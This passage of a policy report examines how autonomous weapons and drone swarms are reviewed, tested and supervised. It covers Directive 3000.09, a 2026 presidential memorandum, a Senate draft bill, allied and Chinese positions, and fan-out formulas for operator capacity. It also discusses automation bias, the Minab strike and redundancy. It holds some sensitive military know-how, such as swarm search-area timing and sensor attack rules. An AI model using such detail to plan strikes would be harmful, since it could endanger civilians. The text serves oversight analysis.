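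The development review mainly covers design and plans. Officials verify that the design allows for human judgement and keeps the weapon within its limits. They also examine whether the weapon's design and intended use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Lawyers provide a preliminary review, and the developers need a plan for realistic tests that include enemy action.

Before a weapon is fielded, the officials look at test results, operator training, the finished legal review, and arrangements for monitoring changes in the weapon's data and surroundings. They must also verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour found in use. This requirement is sensible because many of Patriot's faults were discovered only in war.

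A modified weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved. This test is hard to apply to machine learning. A team that retrains a drone's recognition software every month has to decide each time whether the change is substantial, and it has an obvious incentive to decide that it is not.

Four groups of weapons skip the senior review:

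- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode intended for autonomous use
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, and that target equipment rather than people
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again by targeting equipment
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming

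Exempt weapons still have to meet the rules on judgement, limits and interfaces, but they go through ordinary procurement. Patriot and Aegis fit the exemption for crewed bases and ships when they defend against a saturation attack, in which more missiles arrive than operators could handle one by one. The 2003 shoot-downs involved this type of weapon, so the exemption probably owes more to forces' urgent need for fast defences than to a good safety record.

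The exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles could matter more in a force made up largely of drones. It does not require the attack to be sudden or massed, or a crew's life to be at stake. If the coastal force added armed drones to guard its six boats, with an operator able to intervene, those drones would not need senior review. The groups that hunt landing craft under supervision would still need it because they attack rather than protect. If those groups could strike only vessels that an operator had marked, they would be semi-autonomous and therefore exempt.

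The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers only the review, so the duties to allow human judgement and respect limits still apply. But the officials who would have reviewed the weapon no longer check that those duties are met before it is fielded.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a Pentagon spokesperson would not comment on the review process when journalists asked about particular weapons. Some secrecy is unavoidable, but even a yearly count of reviews, refusals and waivers would help Congress and the public judge whether the process ever stops a weapon.

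### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, or until about 3 September. No new version appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can examine. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a revision without releasing it.

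The memorandum also orders a review of the directive every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the policy has never before had a fixed revision cycle. Yearly review suits a technology that changes this fast, but it could leave crews working under different rules from the ones they trained under.

The memorandum could be used to justify either stricter or looser rules in the revised directive. It requires national security agencies to make sure that their AI is "controllable", which it defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. That is very close to retained supervision, and a revised directive could make it a requirement for every autonomous weapon. But the memorandum also requires these agencies to speed up adoption and remove "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment, and an official who wants to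 move quickly could easily treat a two-stage senior review as one of those barriers. An earlier Pentagon order, which required AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, had already implied that the department would reassess its previous restraints, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This addresses the Pentagon's worry in its dispute with Anthropic, and it is reasonable on its own terms, since a supplier's remote shutdown would also be an attractive target for an enemy. But it also prevents the supplier from halting a faulty system, which makes the commander's own means of stopping it more important.

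### What the Senate committee wants in law

Congress could make some of these rules harder to change. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence policy bill for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft's framework largely accepts lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, while setting conditions for them.

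The draft would require the Pentagon to ensure that personnel actually exercise appropriate levels of human judgement, whereas the directive requires designs that allow them to. It would also put the existing senior review into law. Weapons would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them and give those operators adequate monitoring data
- include a way to intervene or terminate
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
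- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection

Together these terms come much closer to requiring retained supervision than the directive does. A weapon that nobody can reach after launch would probably not meet them, though it is unclear how the committee would treat one designed to fly beyond radio range. But the terms concern equipment more than staffing, so a force could satisfy them with weapons that allow supervision even if nobody is supervising them, or if one tired officer has to watch 48 video feeds.

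The fail-safe provision needs careful engineering too. Manual control is a safe fallback for a cargo drone that an operator can fly home. It is much less useful for a group of eight attack drones, because one operator cannot fly them all by hand. For such a group, ending permission to attack would usually be the safer default.

The draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could be its most valuable part. The Army knew of serious Patriot faults before they led to deaths but did not act in time. A shared record would let a navy drone team learn from an army accident, provided that units report honestly and somebody has the authority to ground a weapon based on the reports.

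Part of the draft defense bill came from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, who wanted to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The draft would forbid using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also mandate a command for robotics and autonomous systems, which the Pentagon is already pursuing as its Autonomous Warfare Command. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcomed the moves in Congress but argued that important gaps remained in protecting civilians.

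None of these terms is law yet. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the House and Senate both released versions of the defence bill on 8 December 2026, with differences remaining. The committee's terms will bind the Pentagon only if both chambers pass a bill that includes them and the president signs it.

### Who tests whether weapons comply

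Under the directive, the armed service that develops a weapon must also test it. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees tests during development. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads a separate Pentagon office, oversees standards for operational tests, which should resemble real use against an adaptive enemy. The office approves the test plans for major programmes and others designated for its oversight, and judges whether those weapons have met the standards.

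Outside review of test plans matters because a service that wants a weapon has reasons to set it an easy test. An outside office with enough staff can reject a test plan that is as predictable as the Aegis tests of the 1980s before anyone spends money on it.

The office is shrinking. In a May 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reported. The Senate committee's draft, meanwhile, would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. Congress may restore the money. If it does not, the services will still have a duty to test, but fewer people will be able to challenge the results.

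The loss would continue after a weapon enters service. Under the directive, the office sets requirements for collecting data on fielded weapons and for testing later changes. A software update that alters when a drone switches from searching to attacking may require a new operational test of the whole system, but only as the office directs. Drone makers can release updates far more often than a staff of 46 can examine them. Many cheap drones may also never count as major programmes, in which case the office would examine them only if somebody designated them for oversight.

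The Pentagon's work on responsible AI is also behind schedule. This affects weapons directly because the directive requires their AI to be consistent with the department's responsible-AI plan and takes its definition of "robust AI" from that plan. GAO found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts remained incomplete in April 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The division responsible had filled three of its ten posts by February, and its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials also told GAO that projects using AI, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The unfinished plan makes it harder for reviewers to apply a common standard, though it does not prove that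 any particular weapon is unsafe.

### Britain, NATO, Australia and China

British policy resembles American policy in substance but uses different terms. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean watching in real time or setting the weapon's operating limits beforehand. The ministry gives the example of a ship whose defences may have to fire on hypersonic missiles faster than a person can react. Like the Pentagon, it therefore does not rule out attacks that no person approves individually.

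NATO has agreed on principles for AI in general but has no rule for weapons. Its 2021 strategy includes a principle of "governability", under which users should be able to detect unintended consequences and disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The wording is nearly the same as the Pentagon's. Each member still approves its own weapons, so two allied units in one operation could use drones with quite different ways of stopping them.

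Australia described its "system of control" in a 2019 paper for the UN talks. It treats control as something built up over a weapon's life, through legal review, design, testing, training, rules of engagement, targeting procedures and review after an attack. This has the advantage of not depending on one person at a screen doing everything right. But nearly all of these controls operate before launch or after impact, so a force could have them all and still lack a way to halt an attack in progress.

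China puts the most emphasis on people's ability to stop a weapon, at least in its stated position. Its 2022 working paper for the UN talks divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable types. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous but remains under human control, and people can suspend it at any time.

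The paper's wording suggests that a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable. If so, the prohibition would cover almost nothing that a competent military would want, since an indiscriminate weapon that nobody can stop endangers its owner. Many weapons would fall between the two categories, including a missile that discriminates well but cannot be called back. The standard for acceptable weapons is more demanding than anything in Directive 3000.09, but it is a diplomatic position and does not show what orders Chinese commanders receive.

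### The talks at the United Nations

No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. States have discussed one in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose consensus rule lets any member block a decision. In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, but did not decide whether it would be binding. The group is to report to the convention's review conference, scheduled for November 2026.

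In 2025 the group's chair circulated drafts that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines British and American vocabulary with the word "control", which many other states and campaigners prefer. The suggested measures included limits on the types of target and on an operation's duration, area and scale. These are effectively engagement limits, and states with very different views on a ban have been able to discuss them. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to go further and prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict.

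Supporters of a treaty, frustrated with the Geneva process, also took the subject to the UN General Assembly. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution that set up consultations in New York, while Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. In late 2025 the United States joined Russia in opposing a further resolution. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and a treaty without the main producers of these weapons would have a limited effect on how they are built. Existing law still applies to all states, including the duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to take precautions in attack.

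### A swarm arrives and the tanks have scattered

Just Security describes a swarm launched at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, which is a hard case for all these rules. At launch, the swarm counts as semi-autonomous under the directive, because an operator may select a "specific target group" as well as a single target. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a general class, such as every tank of a certain model, is not.

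Suppose the twelve tanks in the formation were all within 500 metres of a central point when the scouts lost sight of them, and they can drive at 15 kilometres an hour across country. Twenty minutes later, each could have travelled 5 kilometres and be anywhere within 5.5 kilometres of that point. The area to search has grown from about 0.8 square kilometres to 95, roughly 120 times as much. This larger area could easily contain friendly tanks, or a disabled tank whose crew is trying to surrender.

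A commander could argue that the brigade selected those twelve tanks, and that they remain the same targets however far apart they drive. This is convincing if scout drones have tracked each tank continuously and can pass its position to the swarm. Without that tracking, a drone that finds a lone tank can at best recognise the model and cannot tell whether it is one of the twelve. The drone is then attacking a type of target, which makes it an autonomous weapon in practice.

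The directive's definition is open to some dispute because it depends on which targets a weapon is "intended" to engage, but the directive's treatment of homing missiles is a useful guide. A missile that finds its target after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximise the chance that only the selected targets will be in view when its seeker switches on. The directive sets no minimum for that chance, but a brigade that lets the search area grow 120-fold could hardly argue that its tactics meet this condition.

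If the swarm has a communications link, it can send back pictures of the tanks it has found, and an operator can select targets again. If it has no link and finds no formation within its limits, it has to break off. It may hunt for single tanks only if senior officials have approved it, or waived their review, for use as that kind of autonomous weapon, and only within the area and time its commander set. The brigade cannot grant that permission itself. The directive makes the senior commanders of US forces in each region responsible for ensuring that no one uses a weapon outside the exempt categories without specific approval.

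Other rules would lead to somewhat different results. Under British policy, carefully chosen limits on area and time could count as enough human involvement, even if nobody watched the attack. A swarm that could not receive orders would fail China's test for an acceptable weapon because people could not suspend it. The Senate committee's draft would require records of target selection, which investigators could use to determine whether a drone had struck a tank that scouts were tracking or one that merely looked like a target.

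The directive requires an attack to fit the period that the commander intended, but gives no method for choosing that period. The brigade can calculate it from the size of the search area. If the brigade limits the search to within 1.5 kilometres of the central point, a tank that starts 500 metres from that point needs four minutes to reach the edge. The approval should therefore lapse four minutes after the last sighting unless a scout renews it. A swarm that is twenty minutes away can arrive with a valid approval only if someone keeps the tanks in view until then.

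## How many machines can one person supervise?

A scout who must keep twelve scattered tanks in view can do little else. Every limit that a person must renew, check or enforce takes some of their attention, so a force with plenty of drones can still run short of supervision. A simple formula gives a first estimate of fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise at once.

### The fan-out formula

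Suppose a drone can run safely for a time NT (neglect time) with nobody attending to it, and then needs a person's attention for a time IT (interaction time). While the first drone runs by itself, the supervisor has time to deal with NT/IT others. Counting the first drone as well:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Suppose each aerial drone in the invented coastal force can run safely for 240 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, perhaps to confirm that it is searching the right stretch of water. One person can then supervise 240/30 + 1 = 9 drones, so the force needs six supervisors for all 48.

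Nine drones at 30 seconds each take 270 seconds, which is one drone's full cycle, so a supervisor with nine drones is always busy. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Under a 70 per cent limit, one supervisor could handle six drones, and the force would need eight supervisors.

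Cummings and Mitchell also corrected the formula for waiting. A drone in difficulty may have to wait because its supervisor is busy with another one, or because the supervisor has not noticed that anything is wrong. If the average wait is WT:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

A 30-second wait cuts the coastal figure to 240/60 + 1 = 5 drones per person, so the force needs ten supervisors instead of six. Cummings and Mitchell point out that even the corrected figure is an upper limit, and a particular person may manage fewer.

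In an experiment to test how much waiting matters, 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated drones that were attacking air defences. Accounting for waiting cut estimated capacity by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on how much the software helped. Those percentages are rough because only three people were tested at each level of help. But problems the operator had not noticed were clearly the main source of delay, accounting for 63 per cent of it in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones.

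The choice of NT matters at least as much as the correction. The formula came from work on ground robots, where NT is the time before a neglected robot's performance falls below an acceptable level. For an armed drone, NT should be the time before it could do something its supervisor would have stopped. A drone crossing empty sea on its way to a search area might be safe for several minutes. Once it is among fishing boats with permission to attack, even 30 seconds might be too long. At 30 seconds, the original formula gives two drones per person and 24 supervisors. A force staffed for the flight out will have far too few supervisors when the drones arrive.

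No single ratio can therefore serve as a standard. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) likewise consider it impractical to name one swarm size that a person can manage, because the limit varies with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour.

### Groups and simultaneous alarms

One person can supervise many more drones by directing groups instead of individual drones. If each group of eight runs safely for 240 seconds and then needs 60 seconds of attention, one person can supervise five groups, or 40 drones, and two people can cover the whole coastal force. Grouping saves attention when the supervisor only has to check whether a group is in the right place and whether to recall it, but not when somebody has to judge each target. If eight drones find eight vessels in the same minute, the supervisor has eight judgements to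 make, which take four minutes at 30 seconds each.

The formula also treats the drones as if they need help one at a time. In practice, requests overlap. If each of nine drones needs attention at random for a ninth of the time, two or more will need it at once about a quarter of the time, even before a backlog builds up.

Alarms with a shared cause are far worse. If a jammer sets off alarms on all 48 drones at once and six supervisors have eight drones each, the last drone in each queue waits three and a half minutes while its supervisor deals with the other seven. With ten supervisors the longest wait is still two minutes, and answering every drone immediately would take 48 people. Hardly any force could spare that many, so a supervisor needs an order that stops the whole group and gives people time to work out what has gone wrong.

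Sudden changes in the number of drones can also make supervision harder. For example, a supervisor may have to take over eight more drones at once when a colleague drops out. Hunt and colleagues studied such changes with 34 online participants, who watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Changes of two or four drones from one clip to the next had no clear effect on accuracy, but a jump of eight lowered it. Participants also tended to report a higher workload after small reductions than when the number had stayed the same.

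The task was artificial. Software can easily report a missing drone, and Hunt and colleagues expect real operators to spend more time assigning tasks and handling new problems. Their results are still a reason to hand over drones a few at a time when the situation allows.

### DARPA's swarm exercises

The most detailed evidence with real machines comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It began in 2017 and aimed to let small infantry units use large swarms in cities, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). Timothy Chung, the programme's manager, wanted a single operator working alongside a swarm commander rather than hundreds of soldiers "running around with joysticks in their hands", as the U.S. Army's *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* reported.

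The last exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, an Army base on the Kentucky-Tennessee border. Two teams had to find and secure important targets with small, mostly commercial drones and ground robots. Printed tags on walls and boxes stood for enemy fighters, civilians and bombs. The robots read the tags with their cameras and "attacked" by Bluetooth.

On one team, led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN, a single person wearing a virtual-reality headset gave all the commands from a command post without a direct view of the swarm. The headset showed a three-dimensional model of the town, and the commander chose from a library of group tasks, such as surveying every side of a building. Software picked suitable vehicles for each task, and each vehicle planned its own route. In an interview for Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*,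 Julie Adams, the roboticist who led the workload study, compared these tasks to a quarterback's plays, because the commander picks one, adjusts it to the conditions and sends it out. Aircraft with low batteries could also request their own replacements, which the commander would otherwise have had to arrange every few minutes.

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of the team's two commanders during their shifts. An algorithm combined readings of mental, physical, speech and hearing demands with a model of visual demands, and classified totals above a threshold as overload. Only 3.2 per cent of 12,181 usable estimates counted as overload, which would be about seven minutes in a shift of three and a half hours.

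Adams told the interviewer that overload typically lasted three to five minutes and came in stressful conditions, such as a day when gusts reached 29 miles an hour. Commanders' workload rose while they prepared a new play and fell sharply once they had issued it. Starting a ready-made mission plan barely changed their workload. The commanders rated their workload every ten minutes, and said afterwards that they had never felt unable to continue. Adams and colleagues answer "Yes!" to the question in their paper's title.

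That answer is fair for the job they studied. Both commanders belonged to the team and had trained on its system, so an ordinary soldier might do worse. More importantly, a workload estimate measures how busy a commander was, not whether the commander would have noticed a drone about to attack the wrong target. The tags also made identification much easier than it would be in war, since real fighters and civilians carry no machine-readable labels. A few minutes of overload can also matter a great deal with live weapons, as the Tornado shoot-down showed.

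### Launched, steered and supervised

Published swarm sizes often count the machines that a team owned, launched or sent orders to. A person supervises a machine only if they could notice it going wrong and stop it in time, so the number of supervised machines can be much smaller.

Raytheon BBN's swarm operated with far fewer vehicles than the team had planned. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) reports that the team hoped to bring at least 250 vehicles to the final exercise but had 183. On 16 November it set out 91 of them and launched 74 during the shift, many more than once. Most aircraft returned within 15 minutes because they had finished their tasks, run low on power or met a simulated enemy. Staff then changed the batteries by hand. Adams said that the team deployed more than a hundred vehicles simultaneously during the exercise, so 16 November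 was not its largest deployment. Some of the team's missions included virtual vehicles, which the commander directed in the same way as real ones.

The commander also steered some vehicles more than others. After launching the plan, the commander spent part of the next 15 minutes nudging or stopping vehicles that had blocked one another's way. The other aircraft followed their tasks without a new order for much of the flight. Buildings and trees occasionally cut some vehicles off from the radio base station, and a commander cannot stop a vehicle that is out of contact.

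The other team, from the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, reported a larger number. By the end of the exercise it had 174 vehicles in use at once under what *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) calls a single operator. In one mission the operator could deploy every available vehicle with nine group tasks and 14 shapes sketched on a map. But a separate swarm commander watched the situation and decided what to do next, an engineer monitored the vehicles' condition, and a field officer and eight or nine support staff handled deployment and safety. Counting all of them, there were about 14 vehicles per person. The swarm also did mainly reconnaissance, because its ground robots could not navigate precisely enough to enter buildings. The team left a proper user study for later.

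A mature force would not need all of those support staff, and someone making repairs is not supervising a drone. But the commander and the engineer were doing supervisory work, so 174 to one overstates what one person did.

Combat figures are much lower. In 2025 Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on military technology, quoted a Ukrainian officer whose unit used software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer to operate drones in groups, typically one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. Other units had used up to eight drones together, and the company had tested 25. The typical group of three needed a planner, an operator and a navigator, so there was still one person for every drone, but such a mission had previously taken nine people.

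*Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones* reports that Swarmer designed its software to manage up to 690 drones, but that number is the software's capacity. In the three-drone group, the operator sets the zone, looks at targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video, orders strikes on the ones they choose and can abort the mission. The software handles the flying and works out when each bomber should act. This division of labour works because the operator has only one video feed to judge.

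Larger claims from 2026 need similar care. The *Unmanned Tech Brief Inaugural Edition*, from Ukraine's Arms Monitor, reports a Russian claim that one operator can control up to ten strike drones with a system built around the Supercam reconnaissance aircraft. Ten is believable for sending drones to targets that someone has already chosen, but it is little evidence that the operator could recognise a mistaken target on ten screens. In the United States, *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes software that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. That figure measures how many aircraft the software can coordinate, not how many a person can supervise. An operator in combat would also have to cope with jamming, broken cameras and civilians.

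RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms* argues that one-to-many control makes large numbers of drones usable by getting around the limit of human attention. This is true of steering, because a person who no longer has to fly each drone can direct many more. A force that kept one pilot per drone would waste most of its advantage in numbers. But judging a target takes just as much attention when the flying is automatic. The larger ratios are therefore good evidence that one person can supervise many drones doing reconnaissance, carrying supplies, or attacking targets that people have already examined, but weak evidence that one person can supervise many separate attacks.

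### Lapses of attention and over-trust

Giving each supervisor fewer machines is not enough to keep that person alert. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), a study of people supervising delivery drones, estimated workload never approached the overload threshold, and it fell with each additional routine task. Low workload can still be a problem for a military supervisor, because boredom and complacency can reduce situational awareness just as overload can. Situational awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next.

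In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, operators sometimes lost track of what their drones needed. Some forgot to arm and fire at a target and left a drone circling pointlessly. Others let a drone fly into a danger zone without redirecting it. The researchers recorded this kind of delay only when the operator was doing nothing else. It averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for drones waiting while the operator helped another. Faster controls would have done little to help, because these operators did not know they had anything to do.

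Software meant to help people concentrate can make this worse. One version of the display highlighted periods when several drones would need attention together and recommended schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and their queues grew in the harder sessions. In another version, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator, a human "on the loop", vetoed each action within 30 seconds. To use the veto, the operator had to be looking at the right drone during that time. Users of this version did better, but unnoticed problems and other delays still cut their estimated capacity by 36 per cent.

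Over-trust is a different problem. A supervisor may be looking at the right screen and still accept what it shows too readily, as Patriot crews did in 2003. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 directive, studied this tendency with Lauren Kahn in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They tested how advice from a human or an AI system affected the way 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile.

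People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Trust also depended on how difficult the task was and on whether Horowitz and Kahn had described the adviser as highly competent or well tested.

Members of the public answering a survey don't face the pressures that a trained crew does, so the size of the effect may differ among soldiers. The pattern is still worrying, because a short course on a new system could replace recruits' healthy suspicion with misplaced confidence. Telling crews that a weapon has passed its tests may have the same effect. Training should therefore include cases in which the system is wrong, so that operators learn to recognize its mistakes.

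*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) reviews research on people working with drone swarms, mainly in disaster response, and describes how an organisation can weaken even a competent supervisor's judgement. A swarm's display filters, combines and ranks the sensor data before the operator sees it, so its design affects what the operator can notice. Over time, procedures and training adapt to the display, and questioning a recommendation starts to look like a departure from the job. Operators can then keep formal responsibility while losing any practical chance to interrupt or disagree. A workload measurement would miss this failure, because an operator who approves everything without question may have a comfortable workload. The review is a critical reading of other people's research rather than an experiment, so it cannot establish how often this happens.

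### When approval becomes a formality

The 2026 war with Iran has made this a practical concern even for weapons that are not autonomous. Maven, a system from the American company Palantir, uses AI to help staff find and choose targets, and a person then approves the attack. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

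That is one target every 86 seconds, but the pace alone does not prove that approval was a formality, because many people can review targets in parallel. If each target needed 20 minutes of one reviewer's time, 1,000 targets would take 333 hours of work, which 14 reviewers on duty at all times could finish in 24 hours. Planners may also have examined some targets before the war began. To judge whether approval was a formality, one would have to know how many people reviewed the targets, what information they had besides Maven's, and how often they rejected a target.

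One of the strikes hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. The cause has not been established, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and said that a human makes the final decision.

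Amodei's point about the final decision may well be correct, but it does not establish what went wrong. If the intelligence was out of date, a careful reviewer could have spent an hour checking the target against the same old records and still approved it. A recent image of the site would have helped more than extra time. If people ignored warnings, whoever receives a warning should have the authority to suspend the strike. If people relied too much on AI, reviewers should reach their own judgement before they see the software's. The Pentagon needs to establish which of these failures occurred, because fixing the wrong one would leave other schools at the same risk.

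*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covers a congressional human rights hearing held in September. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a bad recommendation and intervene in time, and said that AI in Ukraine had cut the time for some decisions from hours to minutes.

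Quick approval can be sound when the recommendation is simple and good, and a slow process can also kill people if it leaves troops under fire or lets a target move in among civilians. A low rejection rate is also ambiguous, since reviewers who approve 99 out of 100 targets might be careless or might be getting excellent recommendations.

A commander could use an exercise to test whether reviewers are catching bad recommendations or just approving whatever they are shown. The commander would plant known errors among the recommendations, such as a clinic with a military label or a vehicle that left the site a week ago, and count how many the reviewers catch at the pace they would face in war. If they catch 18 of 20, their review is an effective check. If they catch only two, it is a formality, and the force should slow down, add reviewers or give them better information before relying on them.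 The same exercise would give a more useful fan-out figure for armed drones than a workload score would, because the commander could keep adding drones until the supervisors began to miss the errors.

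## Which kinds of redundancy make a force safer?

Reviewers who catch 18 of 20 planted errors still miss one in ten, so a careful commander will want other safeguards as well. If three safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Real safeguards usually have something in common. Suppose a tenth of each one's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once, such as a power cut. That cause strikes 1 per cent of the time. Each safeguard also fails separately 9 per cent of the time, so the chance of losing all three is:

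0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.011, or about 1.1 per cent

Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared cause. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would cut the risk only to 1.0 per cent, while halving the share of failures with a common cause would cut it to 0.6 per cent. Before adding a safeguard, a force should therefore ask what could defeat the new one and the old ones together.

### More machines

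Spare drones protect a mission against breakdowns and enemy fire. Suppose a search of the bay needs six working drones, and each drone has a one-in-ten chance of breaking down. Six drones would complete the search 53 per cent of the time, and eight would complete it 96 per cent.

Spare drones do not protect against an error in software that every drone runs. Suppose each of the 48 aerial drones in the invented coastal force attacks once, with a 1 per cent chance of choosing the wrong target. The average number of wrong attacks is 48 × 0.01 = 0.48. If the errors are independent, there is a 38 per cent chance of at least one wrong attack, but only about a 0.14 per cent chance of four or more. If the errors are identical, because all the drones run the same program and face the same confusing scene, the average is still 0.48, but there is a 1 per cent chance of 48 wrong attacks and a 99 per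 cent chance of none.

An average error rate from tests cannot distinguish these two forces. The force with identical errors would look better in most exercises, because it would make no mistakes in 99 out of 100, while the other would make at least one in more than a third of them. Adding 48 drones to the force with identical errors would double the size of the disaster and leave its probability at 1 per cent.

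Staggering an attack can limit the harm from an error that all the drones share, which adding more drones cannot do. If the commander sends one drone ahead and checks what it hit before releasing the others, a shared error causes one wrong attack instead of 48. This works only if somebody can see the result and the attack does not depend on all the drones arriving together to overwhelm a defence.

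### Different sensors

A second type of sensor covers conditions that defeat the first. Fog can hide a boat from a camera but not from radar, and a metal decoy that fools a radar may look wrong to a camera. How much safer the force becomes depends on what the software does when the sensors disagree. Suppose a radar and a camera each mistake a fishing boat for a landing craft 5 per cent of the time, and each miss a real landing craft 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another:

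| Rule for attacking | Mistakes a fishing boat for a target | Misses a landing craft |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor only | 5% | 10% |
| Both sensors must agree | 0.25% | 19% |
| Either sensor is enough | 9.75% | 1% |

Requiring both sensors to agree before attacking makes wrong attacks twenty times rarer, but the force then misses almost one landing craft in five. Attacking when either sensor reports a target nearly doubles the wrong attacks, so adding a second sensor can make a force both more effective and more dangerous.

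Civilian engineers have long built systems that move to a safe state when their parts disagree. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions two. On the Airbus A310, two separate programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs stayed too far apart, the system disconnected, and the crew could still fly and land safely. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two programs gave different results. For an armed drone, the equivalent of a red signal is to hold fire and ask an operator.

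Designers also have to decide how a system should treat a missing reply. In 2003 the Tornado's faulty IFF sent no reply to the Patriot battery, whose crew would have expected no reply from a missile either. The IFF check was separate from the radar, but it could clear an aircraft only when it was working, so its failure left the radar's mistaken label uncorrected.

Different sensors can also share a blind spot. If neither the camera software nor the radar software was trained on examples of the local car ferries, which have bow ramps, both may classify a ferry as a landing craft.

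### Separately written software

Engineers hoped to avoid shared software errors by having several teams write the same program without talking to each other. The computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. This method, called N-version programming, gives the full benefit of multiplying the versions' failure probabilities only if they fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption on a program that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor, as a missile defence system might. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions from one specification. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million simulated cases. Twenty-three versions were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed.

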